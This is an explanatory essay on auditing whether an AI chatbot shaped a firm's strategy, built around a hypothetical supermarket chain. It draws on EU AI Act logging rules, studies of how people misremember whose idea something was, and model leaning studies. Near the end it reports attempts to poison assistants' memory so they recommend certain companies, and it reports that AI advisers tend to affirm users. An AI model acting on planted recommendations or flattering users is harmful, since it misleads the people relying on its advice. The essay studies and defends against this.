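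Privacy is another reason not to keep everything. The supermarket's planning record might contain salaries, complaints about colleagues and customer data pasted into a prompt. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance records can be sensitive and can create legal obligations. The chain could let only an outside auditor read the record, but executives may still hesitate to write candidly in chat logs that could become evidence in court.

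Staff who know an auditor will read the record may tailor what they write. An executive who wants the premium range because of her bonus could leave that out of her prompts and keep rephrasing her question until the chatbot recommends expensive food. If she saves only the last conversation, the range will look like the chatbot's idea. She could also consult a chatbot privately before recording what is supposed to be her own judgment. An auditor should therefore compare the official record with material produced for other purposes, such as emails to suppliers, old price lists and bills for AI subscriptions.

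### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging, but mainly to help people monitor risky systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, such as the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

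These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027, for AI systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the designs don't change.

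Strategic advice mostly falls outside these rules. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Act's eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A tool intended only to advise a supermarket on its product range wouldn't qualify. But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the employment category includes systems for deciding on promotion and dismissal, so a tool for choosing which store managers to keep after the switch to premium food would probably be high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of a high-risk category.

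It is less clear whether the logging rules apply to general-purpose chatbots. According to DLA Piper (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk effectively presume that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly excludes them in all the relevant documents. If the final guidelines keep this presumption, the supermarket's chatbot could fall under the logging rules because its developer also markets it for recruitment, even if the chain uses it only for strategy.

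Even then, the logs might not contain what an auditor needs. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention dropped options or judgments people made before seeing the advice. Six months of logs may also be too little to reveal a gradual change. If the supermarket's buyers replace 2% of the remaining cheap products each month, only about 11% will be gone by the time the chain is allowed to delete its first logs.

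## Can the people involved say where an idea came from?

If the logs are missing or start too late, an auditor can still interview the founder, the chief executive and the directors about who first suggested the premium range. Some may have reasons to mislead the auditor, but even those who try to be honest can answer wrongly.

### The AI memory gap

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people remember which ideas were their own and which came from a chatbot. In the study, 184 adults in the UK or the US came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. When participants used it for ideas, they could only paste in its words, so the researchers knew where each idea came from.

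About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
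| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at saying where an idea came from when they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words. They usually claimed the idea as their own, so they did worse than if they had tossed a coin. For ideas that people had thought of and written up alone, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 12 to 1. The odds were 95% lower when the chatbot had the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence. An executive who takes "premium range" from a chatbot's list and writes the strategy paper herself is in the situation where people did worst.

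Her confidence wouldn't help the auditor much. Participants rated their confidence about the source of these ideas at 80 out of 100 on average, compared with 85 for work they had done entirely alone. When a person and the chatbot had each done one of the two steps, participants who correctly identified the idea's source were no more confident than those who were wrong. Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

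We can use these figures to estimate how much the auditor should trust the executive's account. Suppose the auditor knows that she wrote the paper and thinks it equally likely that she or the chatbot had the idea. Participants who wrote the sentence themselves claimed 92% of their own ideas, but also 62% of the chatbot's. If the executive is about as accurate, her saying "it was my idea" raises the probability that it was hers from 50% to only 60%. If she says the chatbot had the idea, the probability that it did rises from 50% to 83%. An admission should therefore change the auditor's mind more than a claim does, provided the executive has no reason to lie.

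### Why people lose track

The usual explanation is what psychologists call source monitoring. People infer where a memory came from, rather than reading it off a stored label, using qualities such as sights and sounds, the time and place, how they felt and how much mental effort they made. If these clues are weak, they rely on how familiar an idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. Reading a chatbot's suggestion and typing one's own idea can leave similar memories, since both happen on the same screen in the same hour. Writing about the suggestion then adds a memory of effort, which people can mistake for the effort of coming up with it.

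Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. When participants recognized a sentence, they remembered the source of its idea about 39% of the time and the source of its wording about 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, tending to credit themselves with the idea and the AI with the wording.

Participants may also have inferred whose idea it was from who had written the sentence, because the test didn't show them the original idea. Who had written the sentence affected their answers about whose idea it was roughly as much as who had actually had the idea. If participants did make this inference, the experiment is a less pure test of memory, but an executive could make the same inference and assume that a strategy was hers because she knows she wrote the strategy paper.

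Earlier research on brainstorming found that people also claimed one another's ideas before AI. But unlike a chatbot, a colleague who suggested the premium range may remember doing so and object when the chief executive takes the credit.

### How similar is this to planning a strategy?

The participants were online volunteers paid to work on problems unrelated to their jobs. They produced 40 ideas in a little over an hour and had no reason to remember them. An executive who spends months choosing between three strategies, with her job at stake, would probably remember more about each. She could also look at her notes and chat history, which the participants couldn't do.

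Other differences could make her memory worse. Explaining the plan to staff, defending it to the board and rewriting it a dozen times could make it feel more like her own. An auditor might also question her after a year instead of a week. Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how longer gaps, repeated sessions or pressure to justify a choice would change the results. The error seems likely to run in the same direction in a boardroom, but the 37.7% figure shouldn't be applied there.

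### Asking who caused the decision

Even if the directors remember every meeting perfectly, they still have to judge whether the chatbot caused the switch when the auditor asks, and people judge humans and AIs differently. In the bank-hacking experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, online participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the human and the AI had each caused the theft.

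| What happened | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |
| AI decides to seek power and to hack | 48 | 78 |

A human who gave the vague instruction to make money got a rating of 51, while an AI that gave the same instruction got 27. This may be because people think an AI needs some human input to act, whereas a human could have decided to hack a bank without any prompting.

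Participants also gave the AI about the same rating whether it chose only the means or the goal as well. They seem to have responded mainly to who chose the crime, which is a problem for anyone relying on witnesses to learn where a goal came from. The study differs from the premium pasta sauce case because it involved a crime and asked strangers to judge a story in which all the facts were given. Still, it seems safer to ask directors who first mentioned the range, and in which meeting, than to ask what caused the decision.

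Participants also rated the human user as less of a cause when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Directors who have just read about a careless AI company might play down their own part.

People inside a company may also find it convenient to blame the AI. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

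### Hiding the use of AI

Many workers hide their use of AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by KPMG, reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Human Resources Director's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, 57% of workers said they had not been transparent about using AI or had avoided revealing it. That figure covers employees in general, not executives, and doesn't distinguish people who hid a spelling check from people who hid the source of a strategy. It may also be too low, since people who hide their AI use from an employer might also hide it in a survey.

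Colleagues can't always say where an idea came from either. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that, in the same survey, 48% of employees in organizations that use AI said they had at least sometimes used it instead of involving other people. If the chief executive worked out the premium range alone with a chatbot, colleagues may not know whether the chatbot suggested it.

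People can conceal an AI's role without planning to deceive anyone. Zindulka and colleagues cite research by Draxler and colleagues on a "ghostwriter effect", in which people feel that a text written by AI isn't really theirs but still don't name the AI as its author. If an interviewer asks "Did you write this?", a person may say yes even though they would answer truthfully if asked about the chatbot.

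### Blaming AI for layoffs

Organizations sometimes have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, and the most evidence for this comes from layoffs. In these cases, companies usually cite AI as the reason for the decision rather than as the adviser that proposed it. But their statements still show how much a company's account can depend on its audience.

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts (21% of the total) in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Yet *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes research in which more than 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many said it had had none on labor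 productivity.

These findings make it doubtful that AI had already replaced all the workers whose job cuts were attributed to it. They don't prove that companies are making up the AI explanation, because a few large employers could account for most of the cuts. Some companies may be cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Others may be cutting jobs because sales are weak, and citing AI because it sounds better to investors.

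A company can also give two accounts of the same decision. In 2024, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make the largest layoffs in its history possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs. According to Fortune (2024), companies want to show investors that AI lets them do more with less, without alarming people about jobs.

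New York asks employers directly whether technology contributed to mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the state's advance-notice form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it must name the technology. In about the first eleven months, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. None of the notices gave AI as a reason. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found none in May 2026, and Giella repeated the finding in December without giving a newer count of notices.

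If even 5% of those employers had ticked the box, there would have been about eight ticks. The zero could be partly accurate, since the New York Fed found in August 2025 that very few firms in its region reported layoffs due to AI. But the question is also easy to skip. According to National Law Review, employers may not know whether it is mandatory, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only reason. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

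An auditor who asks directors "Was AI involved?" will have the same problem. A bill in New York's legislature would instead require employers to describe the tasks they plan to automate and name the AI's supplier. Such details are harder to invent because someone can check whether the software exists and does the work.

### What interviews can still establish

Interviews are most useful for things that no system logged. The founder can describe a dinner with two directors, and the chief executive can explain why she deleted the low-price options. Someone may admit to using a private chatbot, especially if the company promises not to punish them. People are also fairly good at remembering who wrote a text, even when they are wrong about who had the idea. The auditor could therefore first find out who drafted each page, then what that person had been reading.

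It makes sense to hold the first interviews within days of the vote. Nobody has measured how quickly memory for the source of AI ideas fades, but a week was enough to cause serious errors. By the time the premium range has succeeded or failed, directors will also have a stronger reason to claim or disown it.

The auditor should question the directors separately, before they discuss it. If all three say that the founder proposed the range, they may have three independent memories, or they may all be repeating what the founder told them afterwards. Asking each director when and where they first heard of the range can help distinguish the two cases. An assistant who shortened the chatbot's plan may be a better witness than any director, because she has less to gain from the answer.

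The auditor should ask people where an idea came from before showing them any documents. Suppose the chief executive says that she thought of the premium range before she opened the chatbot. Her account becomes much more believable if the auditor then finds an email from the previous month in which she asks a supplier about expensive sauces, and weaker if the range first appears in one of the chatbot's replies. If she had read the chat log before the interview, she could have fitted her story to it without meaning to. Testimony under oath, as in the Krafton dispute, gives a witness a reason not to lie, but it can't correct a false memory that the witness believes.

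## Can AI influence be recognized from the organization's choices alone?

Even without logs or reliable witnesses, an auditor can see that the supermarket chain stopped competing on price and began competing on quality. If AI models give most companies the same advice, that choice may be evidence of whether it came from an AI.

### What AI models tend to recommend

A model's default leaning is the option it tends to recommend regardless of the organization's circumstances. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested seven large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) for such leanings by asking them to choose between two strategies in each of seven areas. One choice was between differentiation, which means offering unique products and brands, and commodification, which means competing on low costs.

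Almost all the models recommended differentiation, according to a summary of the study, the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. The models also nearly always preferred using AI to help workers rather than replace them, and they preferred long-term strategies to short-term ones. The only clear disagreement was over whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths, and ChatGPT tended to favor exploration. Advice to a discount supermarket to go premium is therefore fairly ordinary for these models.

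*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers ran 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often left the models' preferences much the same. The researchers also varied the kind of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, but even detailed descriptions of the company weakened these preferences only modestly.

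*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs developed stable preferences based on small, accidental differences between the options. According to the paper, the order of options in a prompt could bias a model's advice in this way. An auditor measuring a model's leaning should therefore ask each question with the options in both orders.

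These results may not apply directly to the supermarket. The models had to pick one option, but when they could answer freely, they often recommended both, so a real chatbot might tell the chain to go premium and keep its prices low. Context may also matter more than the main study suggests. In *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a pilot replication with 240 runs on two models, details about a specific organization could reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. The pilot is far smaller than the main study, so it doesn't overturn the main result, but it suggests that leanings vary between models, and newer models may lean differently again.

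A model may also give different advice in a conversation than in response to a single question. When Maier and colleagues had people discuss a charity donation with an adviser, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers. An executive who tells a chatbot that she loves low prices may hear that they are an excellent idea, regardless of what the model would have recommended to someone who hadn't stated a preference.

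### How much one choice can prove

Suppose half the companies in an industry do whatever their chatbots recommend and the other half decide without AI. Suppose also that the AI-led companies go premium with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.6. These numbers are invented to show how the inference works. With 100 companies of each kind, we would expect the following.

| | Go premium | Choose low cost |
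|---|---|---|
| AI-led companies | 95 | 5 |
| Other companies | 60 | 40 |
| Share that are AI-led | 95/155 = 61% | 5/45 = 11% |

A company's choice between premium and low cost is more useful for ruling out an AI-led strategy than for proving one. Learning that a company went premium raises the probability that it is AI-led from 50% to only 61%, because many companies go premium without AI. Learning that it chose low cost lowers the probability from 50% to 11%.

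The result also depends on how common AI-led companies are. If one company in ten were AI-led, observing a premium strategy would raise the probability that a company is AI-led from 10% to only 15%.

The figure of 0.6 may be too high for a chain that has sold cheap food for forty years. If only 10% of such chains would go premium without AI, the switch would raise the probability of AI influence from 50% to 90%. But this chain also has a founder who wants to sell better food and managers whose bonuses depend on margin, and both make a switch more likely without AI. The auditor would need to know how often chains with similar founders and bonuses go premium, and there may be too few of them to estimate this.

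Even a low-cost strategy does not rule out AI influence. If AI-led companies chose a premium strategy with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.95, a low-cost choice would lower the probability of AI influence only to 33%. Executives who ask a chatbot how to keep prices low will also probably get a low-cost strategy, so the AI could have chosen all the means without any sign of its leaning toward premium goods.

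### Companies that follow fashion without AI

Fashion is the main alternative to AI influence as an explanation for why an organization adopts a popular strategy. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become similar for three reasons. They face pressure from governments and from other organizations they depend on, they imitate apparently successful organizations when the future is uncertain, and their managers learn to think alike through professional training. Consultants add to the similarity by selling similar ideas to many clients. These influences were all present decades before AI chatbots could suggest strategies.

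Fashion is particularly hard to separate from AI influence because the models learned from the same culture. Romasanta and colleagues think the models' leanings come from business writing, in which words such as "differentiation" sound good and "commodification" sounds bad. The supermarket's executives may have read the same articles and attended the business schools that produced them. In a passage that Rogelberg quotes, the researchers compare an LLM giving strategic advice to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". If the comparison is right, an auditor who sees only the final choice can't tell whether the chain took advice from an LLM or from a junior consultant.

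Checking more choices helps less than we might expect. Suppose the auditor checks seven, and the invented probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 apply to each. If the choices were independent, an AI-led company would have about a 70% chance of picking the fashionable option all seven times (0.95⁷), and another company would have about a 3% chance (0.6⁷). Seven fashionable choices would then raise the probability that the company is AI-led from 50% to about 96%.

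But companies that follow fashion in one area probably follow it in others. Suppose half of the companies without AI pick the fashionable option 95% of the time, and the other half pick it 25% of the time. The average for any one choice is still 60%, but about 35% of the companies without AI now match all seven times. A perfect match then raises the probability that a company is AI-led to only 67%.

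AI can also influence people without making them more alike. Participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* picked up language from their own chatbots, but the researchers found no sign that the participants' advice became more similar. The influence was specific to each conversation. Two supermarkets could get their aims from the same model and end up with different ones, and an auditor looking for similar aims would miss the model's influence on both. AI may also affect which options a company considers, whichever one it picks. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a randomized trial of 305 MBA students in which those helped by a language model came up with more strategic alternatives.

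### The tariff formula

In April 2025, people used a match with chatbots' answers as evidence about how the United States had set the "reciprocal" tariffs it announced on many countries. The journalist James Surowiecki worked out that the rates seemed to come from dividing the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country, then halving the result. For example, if the US imports $100 billion of goods from a country and exports $60 billion to it, the deficit is $40 billion, or 40% of imports, so the tariff is 20%.

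The White House disputed this and published its own formula, according to the newspaper Dawn. But Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that the official formula is the same except for two extra terms, ε and φ, which multiply the imports figure. The government set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, so their product is 1 and they don't change the result.

Users of the social network X then noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all produced a version of the formula. Fortune (2025) quotes The Verge's report that the chatbots did so "with remarkable consistency" when asked for a simple way to get rid of trade deficits and make trade fairer for the US. Fortune called AI use by the White House the best guess so far for the formula's origin.

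The match is weak evidence for that guess. Dividing a trade deficit by imports is an obvious way to turn it into a percentage, and an economist in a hurry might well do the same. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the formula was if officials used a chatbot than if they didn't, and the chatbots' consistency helps estimate only the first of those probabilities. The users also already knew the formula when they chose their questions, so they could keep trying until one worked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the formula on television by pointing to the Council of Economic Advisers, a group of economists in the White House. His account could be incomplete, but a chatbot's ability to produce the formula doesn't contradict it.

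Unusual details would be better evidence. The same strange mistake in two students' exams suggests copying far more than the same correct answer does. The think tank AEI argues that an error in the official formula makes the tariffs it attributes to other countries four times too high. If chatbots had produced the same error before the announcement, with the same values of ε and φ, the case for a common origin would be much stronger. Even then, officials and chatbots might both have copied it from an earlier paper.

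Users' questions already contained the aim of eliminating trade deficits, which Donald Trump had complained about for decades. If an official did ask a chatbot, it probably supplied a method for pursuing an aim the president already had.

### Looking for a sudden change

Timing can sometimes distinguish AI influence from fashion. Fashions usually spread gradually, whereas a company may start using software in a particular week. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this difference to study gas stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

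*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by team members Clark and Ershov, explains the method. The researchers tracked four things at each station: how many times a day it changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals' prices, and how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil and in the local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most clearly. A single change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, just when the software was arriving, which makes it more likely that the method found the right stations.

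The researchers then had to separate the software's effect from other differences between the stations that bought it and those that didn't. An ambitious manager, for example, might install the software and raise prices for unrelated reasons. They therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether its headquarters supported it. Support from headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt, but depends less on the station's manager than the station's own decision does.

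Adopting the software raised profit margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, it should have helped stations without competitors too. This suggests the software weakened competition, a concern also raised in the lawsuits against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents.

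This is strong evidence that software changed what the stations did, but it doesn't show that the software changed their goals. The owners wanted profit, and the software was meant to find it. At most, the software may have introduced a way to profit that no owner had chosen, which was to stop undercutting rivals.

In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), Sheng, Sun and colleagues inferred hedge funds' use of AI from their trades. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' calls with investors and asked it about the companies' plans. They then measured how much its answers helped explain each fund's trades beyond what ordinary financial figures could. For example, if the financial figures explain 40% of the variation in a fund's trades and adding ChatGPT's answers raises this to 46%, the fund scores six points.

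A fund could score well by coincidence, so the researchers ran the same test on years before ChatGPT was available. The test wrongly flagged about 2% of funds. After allowing for this, they estimated that 19% of hedge funds had started using generative AI in 2022. That seems high, because the public couldn't use ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, although programmers had access to an underlying model from March. Testing earlier years also can't reveal false alarms caused by something else that changed in 2022, such as funds hiring better analysts.

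An auditor could look for similar breaks at the supermarket. If the average price of new products, the number of organic suppliers and the share of cheap brands all changed within weeks of the buyers getting a chatbot, the chatbot would be a plausible cause. But if a new chief executive introduced the chatbot when she arrived, she could have caused all of these changes herself.

### When the chatbot stops working

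*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, points out that people who adopt AI early may be more skilled or motivated than those who wait, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Outages avoid much of this problem because a company doesn't choose when its chatbot fails, and the sudden loss of access affects everyone at once.

Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where researchers can observe decisions minute by minute. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in each stock during an outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Trading by retail investors, individuals who invest their own money, fell by 5.6% during outages. Indirect measures of disagreement between investors rose, and the prices of different stocks moved together less. The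 paper concludes that ChatGPT had been making investors' beliefs more alike.

This similarity differs from the kind DiMaggio and Powell described. Investors can keep copying one another while ChatGPT is down, so imitation alone wouldn't explain why the similarity weakens during an outage and returns afterwards. The researcher acknowledges not being able to see what anyone had asked ChatGPT or link its use to individual accounts. Some investors may also have switched to another chatbot, in which case the real effect of AI would be larger than the estimate.

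Outages can also show whether people whose choices match an AI's answers are using that AI. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research in which Xiumin Martin and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge the mood of companies' earnings calls, then checked whether investors traded accordingly. Retail investors' trades began to match ChatGPT's judgments almost immediately after its release, and the match almost disappeared during outages. Short sellers, who profit when a stock falls, had been trading in line with such judgments since before ChatGPT existed. Martin thinks they were using earlier AI tools, though skilled people reading the same transcripts might have reached the same conclusions. An auditor who didn't know the dates of the release and the outages could have mistaken the short sellers for ChatGPT users.

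*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) combines the two kinds of evidence. It measures how closely students' answers resemble ChatGPT's, and it estimates the effect of relying on ChatGPT from outages that happened while students were working on a question. The supermarket could do something similar with its buyers' monthly choices. Suppose 30 of every 100 products they pick on ordinary days cost more than the ones they replace, but only 18 of every 100 during outages. The chatbot would seem to account for about 12 of the 30. The auditor should also check the following days, in case buyers had put off their more expensive choices until the chatbot was working again.

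An outage of a few hours reveals little about a strategy that a board discusses for months. A longer interruption began on March 31, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, shares of Italian companies more exposed to the technology fell by about 9% compared with those of less exposed companies. But share prices reflect what investors expect a company to be worth, so they can't show whether any company's aims changed.

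### When the model changes

An outage works like the removal test because it shows what people do without the AI. To see whether the AI's leanings determine the content of a goal, an auditor needs something closer to the swap test. Developers sometimes provide this when they replace a model. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to GPT-4o for most users. Companies using ChatGPT were suddenly getting advice from a different model, even if their leaders, incentives and questions stayed the same.

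Suppose an auditor has records of product choices from 50 chains that use ChatGPT and 50 that use another developer's chatbot. After ChatGPT's model changes, the premium share of new products rises from 40% to 55% in the first group and from 40% to 45% in the second. The second group's increase shows roughly what would have happened anyway, for example because shoppers had more money to spend, so the change of model may account for about ten percentage points of the first group's increase.

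This comparison works only if the old and new models favor different strategies. The models that Romasanta and colleagues tested almost all favored differentiation, so replacing one with another might not visibly change whether chains choose a premium strategy, even if every chain follows its chatbot's advice. Exploration would be a better choice to study, since the models' recommendations on it differed. The new model may also differ in other ways, such as giving clearer answers that executives are more inclined to follow. And a board that approved its strategy before the change may not revisit it for years.

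### Why behavior can't reveal what an organization wants

All these methods look for an AI's effect on what an organization does. Inferring what the organization wants is harder still, even for someone with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about this. They represent an agent's preferences as a reward function R, which scores the possible actions in each situation. A planner p turns those preferences into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

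p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. If the agent plans perfectly, its behavior reveals much about what it wants. But people make mistakes, so the observer has to allow for imperfect planners. Any preferences can then fit the behavior, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and still produces π. For example, the supermarket's switch to premium food fits all of the following descriptions.

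| What the chain wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Higher profits | It correctly predicts that expensive food will earn more |
| Cheap food for poor families | It wrongly believes that expensive sauces will pay for cheap staples |
| To lose money | It always picks the opposite of what would achieve its aim |
| Nothing in particular | It does whatever the chatbot recommends |

More observations don't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the planner and the preferences. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the agent wants nothing and just happens to follow π. Reversing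 both the preferences and the planner, as in the third row, also gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one.

A realistic explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to include the size of each human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include the strength of this effect for each product. This part of the argument is less certain than the rest, because Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

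People nevertheless infer one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. An auditor might assume, for example, that managers don't knowingly cut their own pay and that directors understand simple accounts. Those assumptions make the third row of the table very unlikely. If the chain also keeps the premium range after learning that the range loses money and raises bonuses, the auditor can reasonably suspect that the chain values the bonuses more than profit. Without such assumptions, the losses would be equally compatible with a board that wanted to lose money.

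The auditor should state these assumptions because they can determine the answer. Suppose a board that once wanted cheap food starts choosing premium food after consulting a chatbot. The board's preferences may have changed, or it may still want cheap food and the chatbot has led it to act against its own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the second case as overriding a person's preferences, which they define as putting someone in a situation where their behavior serves those preferences badly. But they acknowledge that this definition has no natural baseline, so an AI that fails to correct a person's existing mistakes would also count as overriding.

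They illustrate one way out with a poker game. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice stays in the hand. Perhaps she wants to win money and has calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or perhaps she is attracted to him, thinks from his confidence that he has them and wants him to win. She makes the same move either way, even though the two aims are opposites. But if we could read the procedure she follows, we might find that it estimates the odds from the cards and ignores Bob's behavior, which would suggest that she wants the money. We would still have to be sure that the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to. An auditor can't examine a director's thinking this closely, but can test a chatbot by asking it the same question under many conditions.

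## How can an auditor test what the AI itself is inclined to pursue?

An auditor can find out whether the chatbot has a default leaning toward premium food by repeatedly asking it the board's questions. If it does, the board will want to know who, if anyone, gave it that leaning.

### Four origins of a leaning

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust its behavior using examples of good answers (finetuning). Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested which stage matters more for biases such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer towards it. They took two pretrained models and finetuned each separately on its own examples and on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same finetuning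 examples. The models were small, and the study tested biases rather than business aims, but a leaning toward premium goods could plausibly come from the training text without anyone having chosen it.

Developers train some leanings into a model on purpose, such as a reluctance to judge loan applicants by nationality, but others are side effects. Smith, Eslami and colleagues note in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) that training a model on people's preferences can accidentally reward it for agreeing with them.

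A leaning can also come from the system instructions. A vendor that sells planning software to a grocery chain might tell its chatbot to favor suppliers who pay a commission, or the chain's finance department might tell it to always put profit margins first.

Outsiders may also plant an objective. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) found 50 attempts over 60 days by 31 companies to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources or recommend them. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted instruction. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

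| Origin | Whose goal is it? | What would remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Nobody's in particular | A model with different training |
| Deliberate training | The developer's | A model with different training |
| System instructions | The vendor's, or that of whoever wrote them at the chain | Deleting the instructions |
| Planted objective | The outsider's | Clearing the chatbot's memory and removing outside documents |

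In the last three rows, a human goal reaches the board through the AI. The auditor can't tell the first two rows apart by changing the model, because that changes the training text and the developer's choices together. To tell them apart, the auditor would probably need the developer's help.

### Replaying the supermarket's prompt

A replay needs the whole recorded prompt, including anything in the chatbot's memory. An auditor who used a fresh account would lose any planted memory and could wrongly conclude that nobody had interfered. The test could then go as follows:

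1. Send the recorded prompt 100 times without changes and count how often the chatbot recommends a premium range.
2. Reverse the stated aim. If the executives asked how to sell better food, ask how to sell cheaper food.
3. Restore the original aim, but remove the bonus scheme from the prompt and the files.
4. Restore the bonus scheme and send the original prompt to a different model.

The table gives invented results, as premium recommendations per 100 runs.

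| Recorded prompt | Aim reversed | Bonuses removed | Different model | Most likely source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 88 | 91 | The executives' request |
| 90 | 82 | 15 | 88 | The bonus scheme |
| 90 | 84 | 87 | 12 | This model's leaning |
| 90 | 86 | 88 | 90 | Unclear |

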